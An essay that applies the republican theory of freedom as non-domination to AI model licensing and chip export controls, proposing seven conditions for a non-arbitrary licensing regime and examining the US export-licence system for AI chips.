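# Can democratic accountability make AI licensing non-arbitrary? The republican test applied to real and proposed regimes

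## The republican objection to AI licensing and the reply to it

In political philosophy, republicanism is a theory of freedom. It holds that people are unfree when someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. The idea comes from ancient Rome, where the law distinguished free citizens from slaves, and was later taken up by Machiavelli, the English republicans of the seventeenth century and the founders of the United States. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit did the most to develop its modern form, neo-republicanism.

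Governments have begun to take, or to consider taking, powers over who may build, release or use advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the argument is about whether these powers would prevent disasters or hold back useful technology. Republicans worry first that an official who can forbid a company to release an AI model, or a laboratory to buy the chips to train one, has power over other people, whose freedom then depends on who controls that official.

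### Two ideas of freedom

The more familiar idea of freedom is non-interference, which means you are free to the extent that other people leave your choices alone. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known twentieth-century defender, compared a person's options to doors, all of which must be open. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, replies that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper could shut them at his own discretion, because anyone who walks through still depends on his permission. For Pettit, freedom is non-domination, which means nobody holds arbitrary power over your choices.

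The stock example is a slave whose kindly master never whips him and lets him do more or less as he likes. If freedom is the absence of interference, this slave has a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* points out the odd consequences that he would be freer than a brutal master's slaves, though the law gives both owners the same rights, and that he could become freer still by learning to stay in his master's favour. Republicans think this gets slavery wrong. The slave may well be better off in these ways, but what he can do still depends on what his master feels like allowing. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

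A government can also be a kindly master. In the Persuasion interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit recalls that the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, while declaring that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists no longer had to pay the tax, but they still complained because, as Joseph Priestley explained in 1769, the power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

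So there can be domination without interference. Republicans also believe that someone can interfere with you without dominating you, and this claim matters more for licensing. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she pleads. That evening she pleads, and Bob refuses. He is interfering with her, but he does it on her instructions and must answer to her for how he carries them out, so he is not her master.

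Pettit thinks the law can stand to citizens roughly as Bob stands to Andrea. A speed limit stops people from doing what they might like, but nobody's whim sets it if citizens have an equal share in controlling how the state makes and applies it. On this view, some laws even add to freedom by removing private masters. For example, a law that requires an employer to show cause before firing a worker gives the worker less reason to cringe.

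The philosopher Jonah Goldwater disagrees. He argues that government regulation does interfere with people, and that it seems compatible with their freedom only because it protects them from greater interference. On his view, an authority that forbids people to release AI models can defend itself, as far as freedom goes, by showing that it prevents more interference than it commits. A republican will not accept that as a full defence, because a master could protect his slaves from many bandits and they would still be unfree.

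### Licences for models, controls on chips

AI licensing, in the broad sense used here, covers any rule that requires official permission to develop an AI model, release it or give people access to it, and any official power to order a stop to those activities. In July 2026, for example, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body to which AI companies would submit their models before release. According to Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the body would test models for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and passing would eventually become a condition of deployment in the United States.

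Compute controls apply to the chips and data centres that companies need to train and run advanced models. The clearest example is the export licence, which an American firm must get from the US Commerce Department before selling certain advanced AI chips abroad. A duty to report is weaker. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, required companies with a certain amount of computing power to register with the Commerce Department but gave the department no authority to refuse them.

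People who favour such powers fear that a very capable model could help someone make a pathogen or attack essential computer systems, and that nobody could undo the harm once the model was out. Controlling chips appeals to them because physical objects are easier to track than software. Some developers have also asked for licensing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged Congress to create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable systems. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) gives the main objections: licences protect established companies from competitors and do little about the many models that anyone can download free.

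### The objection

Pettit writes about states in general and does not discuss AI. Applied to an authority that licenses AI models or chips, his account of freedom yields this argument:

1. The authority can stop people from doing things they would otherwise choose to do, such as training a model, publishing it, or using one that somebody else has built.
2. If the authority can do this at will, it dominates those people, however well it uses the power and even if it never uses it.
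3. So the authority cannot answer the complaint by pointing to good results.

The first step covers burdensome licence conditions as well as refusals. Pettit counts three ways of interfering with a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, and misleading someone about it. Refusing a licence removes the option of releasing the model, and requiring a year of tests and a heavy fee replaces that option with a worse one.

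The second step depends on what "at will" means. For Pettit, domination comes in degrees. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere with little difficulty or danger to itself, even if it faces some obstacles. An agency that could block a model by sending a letter, without explaining itself to anyone or facing a court, would be a strong case. The companies under it would presumably behave like the clever slave, hiring people who knew the officials' tastes, dropping projects that might annoy them and praising the agency in public. Even if their licences then arrived promptly every time, a republican would see no gain in freedom.

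The third step, that a good record does not make an authority's power less arbitrary, is the one defenders of licensing tend to find hardest to accept. Suppose an authority has reviewed two hundred models and blocked three, and every expert agrees that those three were dangerous. This is evidence that the present officials are sensible. But the republican aim, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is not to make the master "a better person" but to "render him less of a master", and a good record does not do that, because the next officials will inherit the same power.

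One could resist step one, because Pettit thinks people need protection only in the basic liberties, which are choices that everyone can exercise at once without spoiling them for one another. Nobody has a basic liberty to drive on whichever side of the road they please, and perhaps nobody has one to release a model that can design a plague. If so, stopping such a release takes away no freedom that matters. This seems right, but somebody has to decide which models are that dangerous, and an authority that can decide as it likes can stop harmless models too. Its power then reaches liberties on Pettit's list, such as communicating one's thoughts, trading and choosing an occupation. Although most developers are large companies and the theory is about the freedom of persons, this power also affects the researchers who work for those companies, through their choice of occupation, and the people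 who would have used the models.

### The reply

Republicans want a state strong enough to protect people from private masters, but they have always known that such a state could become a master itself. Pettit argues that the state does not dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling what it does. The second step of the objection therefore holds only for a licensing authority that acts at will. An authority is closer to Bob with the keys than to the kindly master if the people subject to its decisions effectively control how it makes them.

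Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for judging whether power is arbitrary. Since every law disappoints somebody, the test is whether those people have reason to think they merely had bad luck under a fair system, or must suspect a will that is hostile or indifferent to them. A company that loses its case under published criteria, before people who would have applied the same criteria to its rivals, can accept the result as bad luck. If it instead gets an unexplained refusal a week after criticising the government, it will suspect hostility, perhaps correctly.

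Pettit describes three kinds of control that together would let a state pass the republican test. Disciplinary control limits what officials can do through the rule of law, entrenched rights, checks and balances, and a requirement to justify decisions by considerations that all sides recognise as relevant. Contestatory control lets people challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and through street protests, which they can do only if they have the necessary information. Selectional control governs who holds office, but it does not require voters to elect the head of an AI agency. Pettit thinks it is almost certainly better to appoint specialised authorities, under conditions of transparency and accountability, because elections would tempt them to please factions.

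The reply also allows an agency some discretion, since no set of rules can foresee every case, especially in a field that changes as quickly as AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, as an example of discretion that need not reduce anyone's freedom, as long as the bank answers to a shared public understanding of its goals and the means it may use. Besides having technical expertise, an agency must give reasons that outsiders can examine, which is difficult when the reasons concern how to build a weapon.

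It also matters who controls the licensing body. The Brookings article, written by a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, reports that the commission's radio-frequency licences drifted from protecting the public to protecting the businesses that held them. A licensing body that serves licence holders in this way is not acting on its own whims, but it is a poor example of popular control.

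According to this reply, a licensing authority could avoid dominating people, but whether any existing one does remains an open question. Making the reply also means conceding the objection's last step, because the reply depends on who controls the authority and not on the results. Philosophers disagree about whether rules or the people affected must do the controlling, and about what a fair system owes people who are regularly outvoted. A regime could also pass the test and still be a bad idea. Most people would not want rules governing every detail of their lives, even if their neighbours had adopted those rules through a faultless process.

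### What republicans have written about AI

Roman republicans distinguished *imperium*, domination by the state, from *dominium*, domination by private parties. Recent writing that applies republican theory to AI is mostly about *dominium*.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the algorithms behind social media and online advertising give companies arbitrary power over their users. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring browses in private mode so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise. No advertisement has interfered with him yet, but he is already adjusting his behaviour to a power he cannot control. Hamilton wants users to have more say over the algorithms, and wants institutions above the nation state to hold the companies to account. Hamilton treats state power mainly as a remedy, and lists the forced sale of TikTok in the United States among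 the measures that curb domination because it brings the algorithm's influence under American legislators. But a republican should also want to inspect the power to make a company sell its product, and Hamilton does not ask who controls that power.

The philosopher Jonne Maas writes about AI in health care, finance, the courts and public administration. *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas 2024) argues that making these systems explainable would not be enough to make them accountable. It imagines a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them, which would not make them any freer. The same argument applies to a licensing authority that publishes its reasons but that nobody can overrule. Maas does not draw that conclusion, because the paper's proposed remedy is regulation by a "democratically legitimate body", together with legal rights that let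 citizens demand a say in decisions about AI. The paper does not explain what would make the regulator legitimate. Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), develops the positive programme, "design for non-domination", which asks developers to treat non-domination as a goal from the start and to consider the laws and economic structures around a system as well as the system itself. The dissertation is about the power that those who build and deploy AI have over everyone else, and none of its six chapters is about state licensing.

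*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) calls for a regulatory body that would license laboratories working on models likely to have new capabilities and would set conditions for deploying them. It starts from "power-sharing liberalism", a theory close to republicanism that gives taking part in government as much weight as protection from it. "Difference without domination" is one of its core values, and it argues that moving authority from companies to public agencies succeeds only if a democratic public steers those agencies. But its remedies are general, such as ranked-choice voting, civic education and better digital tools for public participation. These might improve the legislature that oversees the licensing body, but the roadmap provides no hearing or appeal for a laboratory that is refused a licence.

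Stanger, one of its co-authors, has since come closer to the question. Stanger objects to an arrangement that President Trump set up by executive order on June 2, 2026, under which AI companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. The National Security Agency picks the models by a classified process. Stanger's complaint is a republican one: there is "no exit, no franchise, no appeal", and the rules are secret. Stanger is just as critical of private power. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to offer its most capable model only to some 50 vetted partners may have been responsible, but one firm made it alone. Firms could still control access in this way if licences were abolished. Stanger's own alternative is a federation of small AI systems under libraries and other civic bodies, which leaves open what a state authority with the power to refuse a licence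 would have to be like.

None of these works, then, applies the republican test to state licensing itself. Doing so raises the question of what a regime that licenses AI models or controls chips would need in order not to dominate the people under it. It also raises the question of whether the answer is a matter of fact, which someone could settle for any given regime by examining its laws, courts and record, or whether part of the objection would remain whatever they found.

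## What makes a power arbitrary, and seven conditions for a licensing regime

A licensing authority dominates people if it has arbitrary power over them, but republicans disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some think power is arbitrary when it is not bound by known rules. Others think it is arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control it, or when nothing forces its holder to serve their interests. An authority can pass one of these tests and fail another, so anyone writing a licensing law meant to leave people free has to know which test the authority should pass.

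### Three definitions

None of these philosophers uses "arbitrary" in its everyday sense of random. An official who refuses a licence to every company that criticises the government is predictable, but the companies are no freer for knowing what to expect. Republicans don't simply mean unjust power either. If they did, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, their idea of freedom would become a general account of the human good. People would then have to agree about justice before they could agree about who was free.

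The political theorist Frank Lovett defines arbitrary power in terms of procedure. He defends this view against Pettit's in *What counts as arbitrary power?* (Lovett 2012) and gives the full definition in his Encyclopedia entry. Under this definition, power is not arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and everyone concerned knows what they are. To be reliable, these constraints must hold even when circumstances change, so a rule that officials follow only while newspapers are watching does not count. Lovett's view is close to the traditional idea of the rule of law, but it leaves some room for discretion because a goal can serve as a constraint. An agency whose known goal is to prevent mass-casualty attacks may choose its methods, provided that the goal actually limits what it can do.

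Pettit's early definition, which he restates in reply to a critic in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (2006), is that interference is arbitrary to the extent that nothing forces the person interfering to track the "avowable interests" of the person affected. These are the interests people are ready to avow, whatever a wise adviser might think they ought to want. When the state interferes, the interests that count are those its citizens share. So a regulator can refuse a licence against the applicant's wishes, but in doing so it must track some interest that the company's staff share with everyone else, such as not dying in an epidemic. The philosophers Samuel Arnold and John Harris defended an account of this kind in 2017.

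According to Pettit's later definition, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it, directly or indirectly. He now prefers the word "uncontrolled", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards as a clearer term, not a change of view. That reading has some support, because in 2006 he already described forced tracking as a way for people to control those who interfere with them. But the two definitions can classify the same power differently when somebody else does the forcing. If a friendly foreign government inspected a licensing agency and overruled it whenever it neglected its own citizens' interests, the agency would have to track those interests, but the citizens would depend on the inspectors' goodwill. A defender of the early definition could reply that somebody must force the inspectors too, and that the chain can end only with the citizens. If so, the two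 definitions nearly coincide for any arrangement that lasts.

### Three imaginary agencies

These definitions are about power in general, so applying them to AI licensing takes some invention. Suppose one agency works from a rulebook that bars companies from releasing any model that was trained with more than a stated amount of computation and scores above a stated level on a test of biological weapons knowledge. Everyone can read the rulebook, the courts enforce it, and no official can depart from it. A panel of experts wrote it years ago, and neither parliament nor the public can get it changed.

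On Lovett's account, the rulebook agency does not have arbitrary power. It would if the experts could rewrite the rules whenever they liked, since rules that change daily are no better than none. On Pettit's later account, the power is arbitrary because the people under it have no control over the rules. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit 2019) explains how this can be so even if every official is blameless. A judge who says that the law leaves no choice about a sentence is not interfering at will, and neither is a licensing officer who must refuse an application or lose the job. But a state can impose its will on people through a long line of officials who individually have no choice.

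Under the early definition, the answer is less certain. Perhaps the rulebook served everyone's interests when the experts wrote it, but nothing forces it to keep doing so as the technology changes. Pettit makes a similar point about a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does only what its designers think citizens would wish. He doubts that such a robot could keep up with new technology or with people's changing sense of their own interests. And unless people could reconsider whether to keep it, later generations would live under the will of whoever had installed it. A rulebook that nobody can amend has the same fault, as would a computer program that scored each new model and issued the licence automatically.

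Now take an agency that answers to the public. Citizens elect its board, all have an equal say, and after an open debate the board bans AI models from giving legal advice. Supporters of the ban argued that bad advice ruins people. Suppose they were wrong and the ban leaves poor tenants with no advice at all.

On Pettit's later account this is a bad rule but not domination, and the tenants can put it down to tough luck. If lawyers had pushed the ban through to protect their fees, the tenants would have a stronger complaint, because the account requires reasons that everyone can recognise as relevant. Lovett would judge the decision by its form, so a general ban that everyone knows about can pass, but a board that voted on each model separately, without any criteria, would have arbitrary power however democratic it was. The tenants have the most grounds for complaint under the early definition,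 since the ban goes against an interest they are ready to avow and probably share with most other citizens. Pettit concedes that no real state tracks common interests infallibly, and concludes that there will nearly always be republican grounds for contesting its decisions.

Christopher McMahon, the critic to whom Pettit was replying, thought that republicans could not make this kind of complaint. Reasonable people disagree about what their common interests require, so some procedure has to settle the matter. McMahon argued that whatever the procedure allows will then count as non-arbitrary by definition, so republican theory cannot help the board choose a rule. Pettit answers that a good procedure approves a measure because the measure is already non-arbitrary, and that approval does not make it so. He proposes that the state first rule out measures that conflict with common interests, then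 choose among the rest by a vote, a commission or some other procedure that itself suits those interests. The board could vote on whether safety tests should last six months or twelve, but it could not vote for a ban that served only lawyers. This reply is good in theory, but in practice somebody has to decide which measures to rule out at the start, and people who disagree about a ban will tend to disagree about that too.

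The last agency consists of brilliant and conscientious scientists. It has no published rules, nobody can appeal its decisions, and it has never made a bad one. Its power is arbitrary under all three definitions. No rules constrain it, and the public does not control it. It does track people's interests, but the early definition requires that something *force* it to, because an agency might track them by luck.

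Recruiting more virtuous scientists would not solve the problem, because even a virtuous ruler's subjects depend on the ruler's will. Pettit distinguishes a benevolent ruler, who may be kind for a passing reason such as wanting historians to admire him, from a virtuous one, who would remain kind even if it stopped being pleasant or easy. The virtuous ruler is safer, but anyone can become corrupt or have a weak moment, and republicans have long believed that power tends to corrupt whoever holds it.

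| Agency | Known rules (Lovett) | Control by those affected (later Pettit) | Forced to track interests (early Pettit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rulebook and ignores the public | Not arbitrary, if nobody can rewrite the rules at will | Arbitrary | Depends on whether anything keeps the rules in line with people's interests |
| Answers to the public but adopts a bad rule | Not arbitrary, if it acts by general rules | Not arbitrary, if all share control equally | Arbitrary to the extent that the vote can override common interests |
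| Means well but nobody can check it | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |

Someone who sides with Arnold and Harris could object to the middle two columns. Laws can be public, stable, well enforced and still oppressive, and it seems odd to tell the people who live under them that nobody has arbitrary power over them. Lovett's side can answer that oppression by rule is a grave injustice, but a different one from living at another person's mercy. Likewise, a public that fully controls its licensing agency can still use it foolishly. Pettit answers that good results do not make a state legitimate, although it is hard to imagine a state under equally shared control that produced none.

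The interest account also has a problem, because officials may claim to know people's interests better than the people do. The restriction to avowable interests is meant to prevent this, but it works only if people can tell officials that they are wrong and make them listen, which is most of what the control account requires. A licensing law should include safeguards that more than one of these accounts would support.

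### What it takes to control an agency

It is easy to see how Andrea controls Bob when she gives him the keys to her alcohol cupboard, but harder to see how millions of people could control a licensing agency. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of his book *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) divides control into two parts. People must influence the government, and their influence must push it in a direction they find acceptable.

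Control requires influence with a direction. If ten thousand angry emails panic an agency into changing its rules at random, the senders have influenced it but have no more control over it than before. A good direction is not enough either. Pettit imagines a state governed by a committee whose members may argue only from considerations that matter to everybody, and who face ridicule if they can say only that a proposal would help their own constituents. Everyone could accept the way this committee reasons, but it would still dominate them because nothing makes it reason that way.

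Pettit's solution is to surround the committee with institutions that make it harder and harder to do anything else. These include elections, entrenched rights, public challenges, independent audits and safeguards against the influence of the rich. An expert panel that licenses AI models is in much the same position as the committee before Pettit adds these institutions.

Pettit also requires that people's influence be "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". Influence is individualised when each person has a share in it, which he would secure by letting individuals contest decisions. It is unconditioned when it does not depend on anyone's goodwill, and for this he relies on citizens' readiness to resist. It is efficacious when it is strong enough that people can regard unwelcome decisions as tough luck, which means shielding it from private lobbies and the distortions of electoral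 politics. A complaints panel inside a licensing agency could easily fail all three conditions. For example, it might be a panel that only large developers can afford to use, that the agency can abolish, and that can only give advice.

But nobody can have as much control over an agency as Andrea has over Bob, because Bob answers only to her while an agency has to deal with everyone. Pettit argues that a citizen who demanded special control over the state would be demanding power over other citizens. A developer is therefore entitled to the same control over the licensing authority as everyone else, which does not include a veto. Andrea also chose the terms on which Bob holds the keys, whereas no population will ever agree unanimously on terms for its government. In place of unanimous agreement, Pettit asks for a system of influence that is equally accessible to all and produces constraints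 that anyone willing to live with others as equals could accept.

Consent does not make a power non-arbitrary. A person who voluntarily signs a slave contract is a slave from then on, and an AI company that joins a voluntary licensing scheme may likewise be subject to arbitrary power once it has joined. The right to leave helps only those who have somewhere better to go, so a laboratory that can move abroad gains little if the licensing authorities in every other country also act at will.

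Nobody elects the head of a licensing agency, so all this may seem to have little to do with democracy as most people understand it. Pettit (2025) writes in *The what, the why and the how of democracy* that political scientists of both left and right have come to define democracy as the choice of rulers by competitive election, a definition he thinks is too narrow. The Greek word *demokratia* meant a system in which citizens had a good deal of equal power, and Pettit (2024) points out that Athens, its great example, chose people by lot and held hardly any elections.

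In *Two-Dimensional Democracy, National and International*, Pettit (2005) therefore gives democracy an electoral side and a contestatory side. He observes that few of us would call a country democratic if its courts were not independent, however clean its elections. He has also compared the two sides to writing and editing. Voters write the law through their representatives, and people who challenge laws and decisions edit it. These editors cannot write whatever they like, but they can send a bad draft back.

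In AI licensing, the legislature would write the statute that creates the authority and sets its aims. A researcher who challenged the refusal of a licence would act as an editor, and so would residents who challenged a licence because they feared what the model might help someone do. Editing matters most to those whose votes count for little. In a discussion of Pettit's theory, the think tank IEET describes a "sticky minority", such as a religious or ethnic group, that the majority repeatedly outvotes. Challenging decisions gives its members a second route to influence, although critics doubt that this is enough for people who always lose.

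### When legislatures hand power to agencies

The legal scholar Evan Criddle applied the republican idea to American agencies in a 2011 article. Under the US Constitution, Congress makes the laws, and the nondelegation doctrine supposedly forbids it to hand essential legislative powers to anyone else. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in the nineteenth century and has since relaxed it. Congress may now let an agency make binding rules as long as it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This standard is easy to meet. In 1943, for example, the Court accepted a law that told the Federal Communications Commission to license radio stations in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

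The Court defends this practice as a necessity, because Congress could not do its work without agencies. Criddle thinks the Court has never addressed the republican worry that an agency with broad power to make rules may have a capacity for arbitrary action even if it never acts badly. He would have the courts look to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, rather than have Congress take back all rule-making. On his reading of the cases, delegated power avoids domination if a basic substantive standard constrains it, the agency makes its rules through fair and deliberative procedures, and the agency is subject to both political accountability and judicial review.

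This proposal departs from the usual legal view, which is that due process protects people when an agency decides their particular case but not when it makes general rules. The difference could matter a great deal for AI licensing, because a rule that required a licence for every model above a certain size might affect a small laboratory more than any single refusal of a licence. On the usual view, the laboratory would have no constitutional right to fair procedure when the agency wrote that rule. Criddle's argument also extends to powers that Congress delegates to private entities, so it would cover an industry standards body of the kind Hassabis proposed if the law gave that body power over who may release a model.

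His three requirements draw on more than one theory of arbitrary power. Lovett would favor the substantive standard, Pettit would favor political accountability, and both could support fair procedures and judicial review. He was writing about constitutional law, but a country could adopt his requirements by statute without deciding whether its constitution requires them.

### "Arbitrary and capricious"

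The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the courts mostly check whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and adequately explained its decision. In 1983, for instance, the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags.

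The republican sense is wider because it applies to the power behind a decision, even a power nobody has used yet, while a court applying the Act examines the decision itself. An AI agency that could ban any model at will would dominate developers even if it had so far banned none and given the courts nothing to set aside. An agency that loses in court can often satisfy the legal test by reaching the same result with a better explanation, so the court controls only part of what the agency does. If Congress has exempted an agency from this kind of review, no court will find its decisions arbitrary and capricious, but the republican objection to its power is stronger.

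An agency can also make a decision that is arbitrary in the legal sense without holding arbitrary power in the republican sense. If a well-supervised authority makes one careless decision and a court throws it out, the decision was legally arbitrary, but a republican would see the episode as a sign that the controls work. Pettit allows that a legitimate state will sometimes breach its own constraints, provided the breaches are isolated and, ideally, someone can correct them.

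Ahmed's *Arbitrary Power* offers an account that would cover both legal doctrine and political theory. On this view, power is arbitrary when it is set up in a way that expresses the traits of a caricature tyrant, or allows its holder to express them. When such power is wrong, it is wrong because of that resemblance. This captures what people dislike about an unexplained ban that arrives by post. But it is less useful for judging a whole licensing regime, because people could argue endlessly about how closely an agency must resemble a tyrant before its power counts as arbitrary.

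### Seven conditions for a licensing regime

The seven conditions below are an original attempt to derive a checklist for AI licensing from the work of the philosophers and lawyers mentioned so far, none of whom has written one. Someone else could reasonably draw up a different list.

1. General published rules: the authority applies criteria that cover everyone in the same position and that anyone can read in advance.
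2. Stated reasons: it explains each decision in terms of those criteria.
3. A hearing: the people a decision affects can put their case to the authority, before the decision if possible and soon afterwards if not.
4. Independent review that can stop the measure: a body outside the authority can suspend or overturn the decision while this still makes a difference.
5. Expiry: each order lapses after a fixed time unless the authority justifies it afresh, and a sunset clause ends the power itself on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
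6. Answerability to elected bodies: elected representatives can question the authority, see what it has done and change its powers.
7. No way round the rules: the government cannot get the same result by using some other power that lacks these safeguards.

The requirement for general, published rules comes directly from Lovett, though Pettit wants them too. The dispute is over how detailed they must be. Exact thresholds give officials little discretion but soon go out of date, while an instruction merely to protect the public permits almost anything. Lovett's definition suggests a compromise in which the law sets a known goal and limits the means, and the authority publishes more exact criteria as it learns.

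The requirement to give reasons comes mainly from Pettit. The other accounts also support it, since without reasons nobody can tell whether an official followed the rules or served anyone's interests. But giving reasons does not by itself control power, and Maas's candid dictator would easily meet this condition.

A hearing gives people what Pettit calls individualised influence. Lovett's account supports hearings less directly, because a hearing would add little if the rules were perfectly clear and the facts beyond dispute, but whether a model is dangerous is usually open to dispute. The Encyclopedia's entry states that chances to contest must be open to all persons and groups, which would include the people a model might harm as well as the company that wants to release it. If only applicants get a hearing, the authority will mostly learn what applicants think, and it may come to serve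 them, as the Federal Communications Commission came to serve its licence holders.

Independent review has the widest support of the seven conditions because it makes rules and popular influence effective and provides the compulsion that "forced to track" requires. A reviewer that can only advise therefore does not meet the condition, and neither does a court that takes three years to rule on a model that will be obsolete in one. Republicans disagree about whether judges or elected representatives should have the final word, so the condition requires only a body that is independent of the authority and can stop it.

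The case for expiry is weaker, because none of the three definitions mentions time limits. The best argument for it is that opponents of a permanent power must assemble a majority to end it, when the government should have to assemble one to keep it, as a sunset clause requires. Pettit's worry that later generations would be living under the will of whoever installed a robot government also supports expiry. But answering that worry strictly requires only that people be able to reopen the question, and an ordinary power to amend the law might be enough. Rules that lapse and return in a different form every few years are also hard to rely on, and reliance is what Lovett values in them. If a law protects people from powerful companies, its lapse could leave them less free.

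Lovett and Pettit disagree about whether a power must be answerable to elected bodies to be non-arbitrary. Lovett's definition does not require it, since known and effective rules could come from an unelected source. Pettit considers it essential, but it should not mean that politicians decide individual applications. *An Administrative Jurisprudence*, an essay on the rule of law in American government, derives five principles for agencies (authorisation, notice, justification, coherence and procedural fairness) and finds in them some support for limiting the president's power to direct subordinate officials. If a president could tell the licensing authority which company to refuse, an elected official would control the authority, but the companies would still be at that president's mercy. It is safer if the legislature can hold the authority to account for its general conduct and rewrite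 its powers for the future.

The five principles overlap with the first three conditions. Coherence, roughly the demand that an agency's decisions fit together, is not a separate condition among the seven, although general rules and stated reasons should produce a good deal of it. The seven also omit Pettit's safeguards against the influence of the rich. This is a gap, because even if a regime had hearings, reviews and reports to parliament, large developers could dominate all of them by hiring the best lawyers.

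The last condition follows from Lovett's requirement that constraints be reliable, and from the republican interest in what officials *can* do. If a minister can stop a model either through a careful licensing process or by an unreviewable letter, the process constrains him only when he chooses to use it. Emergencies are the difficult case, because few people would want an authority to hold a month of hearings while a model was helping someone spread a disease. Pettit himself accepts temporary emergency rule as a last resort for a state under democratic control. An emergency power is compatible with the condition if it has safeguards, such as a published definition of an emergency, a short time limit and a prompt hearing afterwards. Without them, officials who find the ordinary process inconvenient will have a reason to declare emergencies.

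## Export licences for AI chips: compute control with little review

The United States already licenses computing power through its export controls on chips. This regime is a good first case for the seven conditions because it has a statute, a staff and several years of decisions. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the government decides which goods with both civilian and military uses need an export licence. Since October 2022, these have included the chips that companies use to train advanced AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the applications.

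### How an exporter gets a licence

ECRA, part of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, gives the president authority over exports. The president must rely on the secretaries of commerce, defence, state and energy, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads "as appropriate". Commerce runs the licensing procedure, but other agencies must take part in decisions, and rejected applicants must be told why. Congress thought most decisions should take about 30 days but did not make this binding. It did forbid the government to charge a fee for considering an application, which became important in 2025.

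The agencies often disagree. A 1995 executive order, which ECRA endorses, lets State, Defense and Energy review applications and sends their disputes through a series of committees. The first is the Operating Committee, whose chair comes from Commerce and usually decides after hearing the other members. On a few subjects, including "emerging or foundational technology", the U.S. Code allows a majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a committee of cabinet members, and finally to the president.

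Exporters have no seat on these committees, but they have some protection. BIS undertakes to tell a company within 14 days how the rules classify its product. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, the applicant has 20 days to respond. It can then appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS, whose decision is final. BIS therefore publishes lists of controlled goods, gives reasons for refusals and offers a limited form of hearing, but everyone who hears the exporter's case works for the president.

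These protections also depend on BIS reaching a decision. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck in the longest backlog in more than thirty years. A company still waiting has not been refused, so it receives no reasons and has no decision to appeal.

### What the courts can still hear

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it, hold proper hearings in formal cases, and defend its decisions in court. ECRA exempts export control from nearly all of this. The exemption covers section 553 (notice and comment), sections 554 to 558 (hearings, sanctions and licences) and sections 701 to 706 (judicial review). The judicial review sections contain the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, so a chipmaker cannot win by showing that BIS ignored the evidence or explained its decision badly.

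The main exception is that BIS must offer a formal hearing before it fines an exporter for breaking the rules. A company accused of one illegal shipment therefore has more protection than a company that loses all its sales to a country.

The exemption predates ECRA. The Export Administration Act of 1979 also had one, and was the only major export control statute that did, according to a National Academies report. After that act lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed ECRA, which restored the exemption.

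There are reasons for having so little judicial review. Judges are not well placed to assess whether a chip would help the Chinese army, and buyers could stockpile chips while a lawsuit held up a control. Secrecy, which people also cite, is a weaker reason. BIS's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) is a rule for protecting classified information that the government gives to a court reviewing an export decision, so BIS evidently expects to litigate with secret evidence sometimes.

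Two kinds of challenge remain. An exporter can argue that a decision violates the Constitution, because the Supreme Court will not read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress says so very clearly. An exporter can also argue that an official exceeded the powers granted by the statute (acted *ultra vires*). This argument succeeded in *Dart v. United States* (1988), where a federal appeals court held that the 1979 act did not allow a Commerce official to reinstate charges against an exporter after an administrative judge had dismissed them.

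*Ultra vires* claims seldom succeed, however, and the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in an unrelated case in 2025. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that Americans may not supply without a licence. The company argued that ECRA did not allow BIS to list it over forced labour. The appeals court refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory command in the statute.

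Courts can therefore review whether BIS may take this kind of action at all, but not whether it had a good reason to take it against a particular company. Pettit's tough-luck test depends mostly on the reasons, since a company that suspects hostility wants someone independent to examine them. The chip regime fails the condition of independent review in nearly every case that would matter to an exporter.

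### A rule for one company

BIS sends a company an is-informed letter to tell it that particular exports now need a licence because of the risk they pose. The name comes from the regulations, which require the exporter to apply once BIS has informed it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) explains that a letter can cover products that no published rule controls. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, weeks before it published the October rule. The lawyer in the article complained that the letters restrict items that are not on the control list and do not treat everyone equally.

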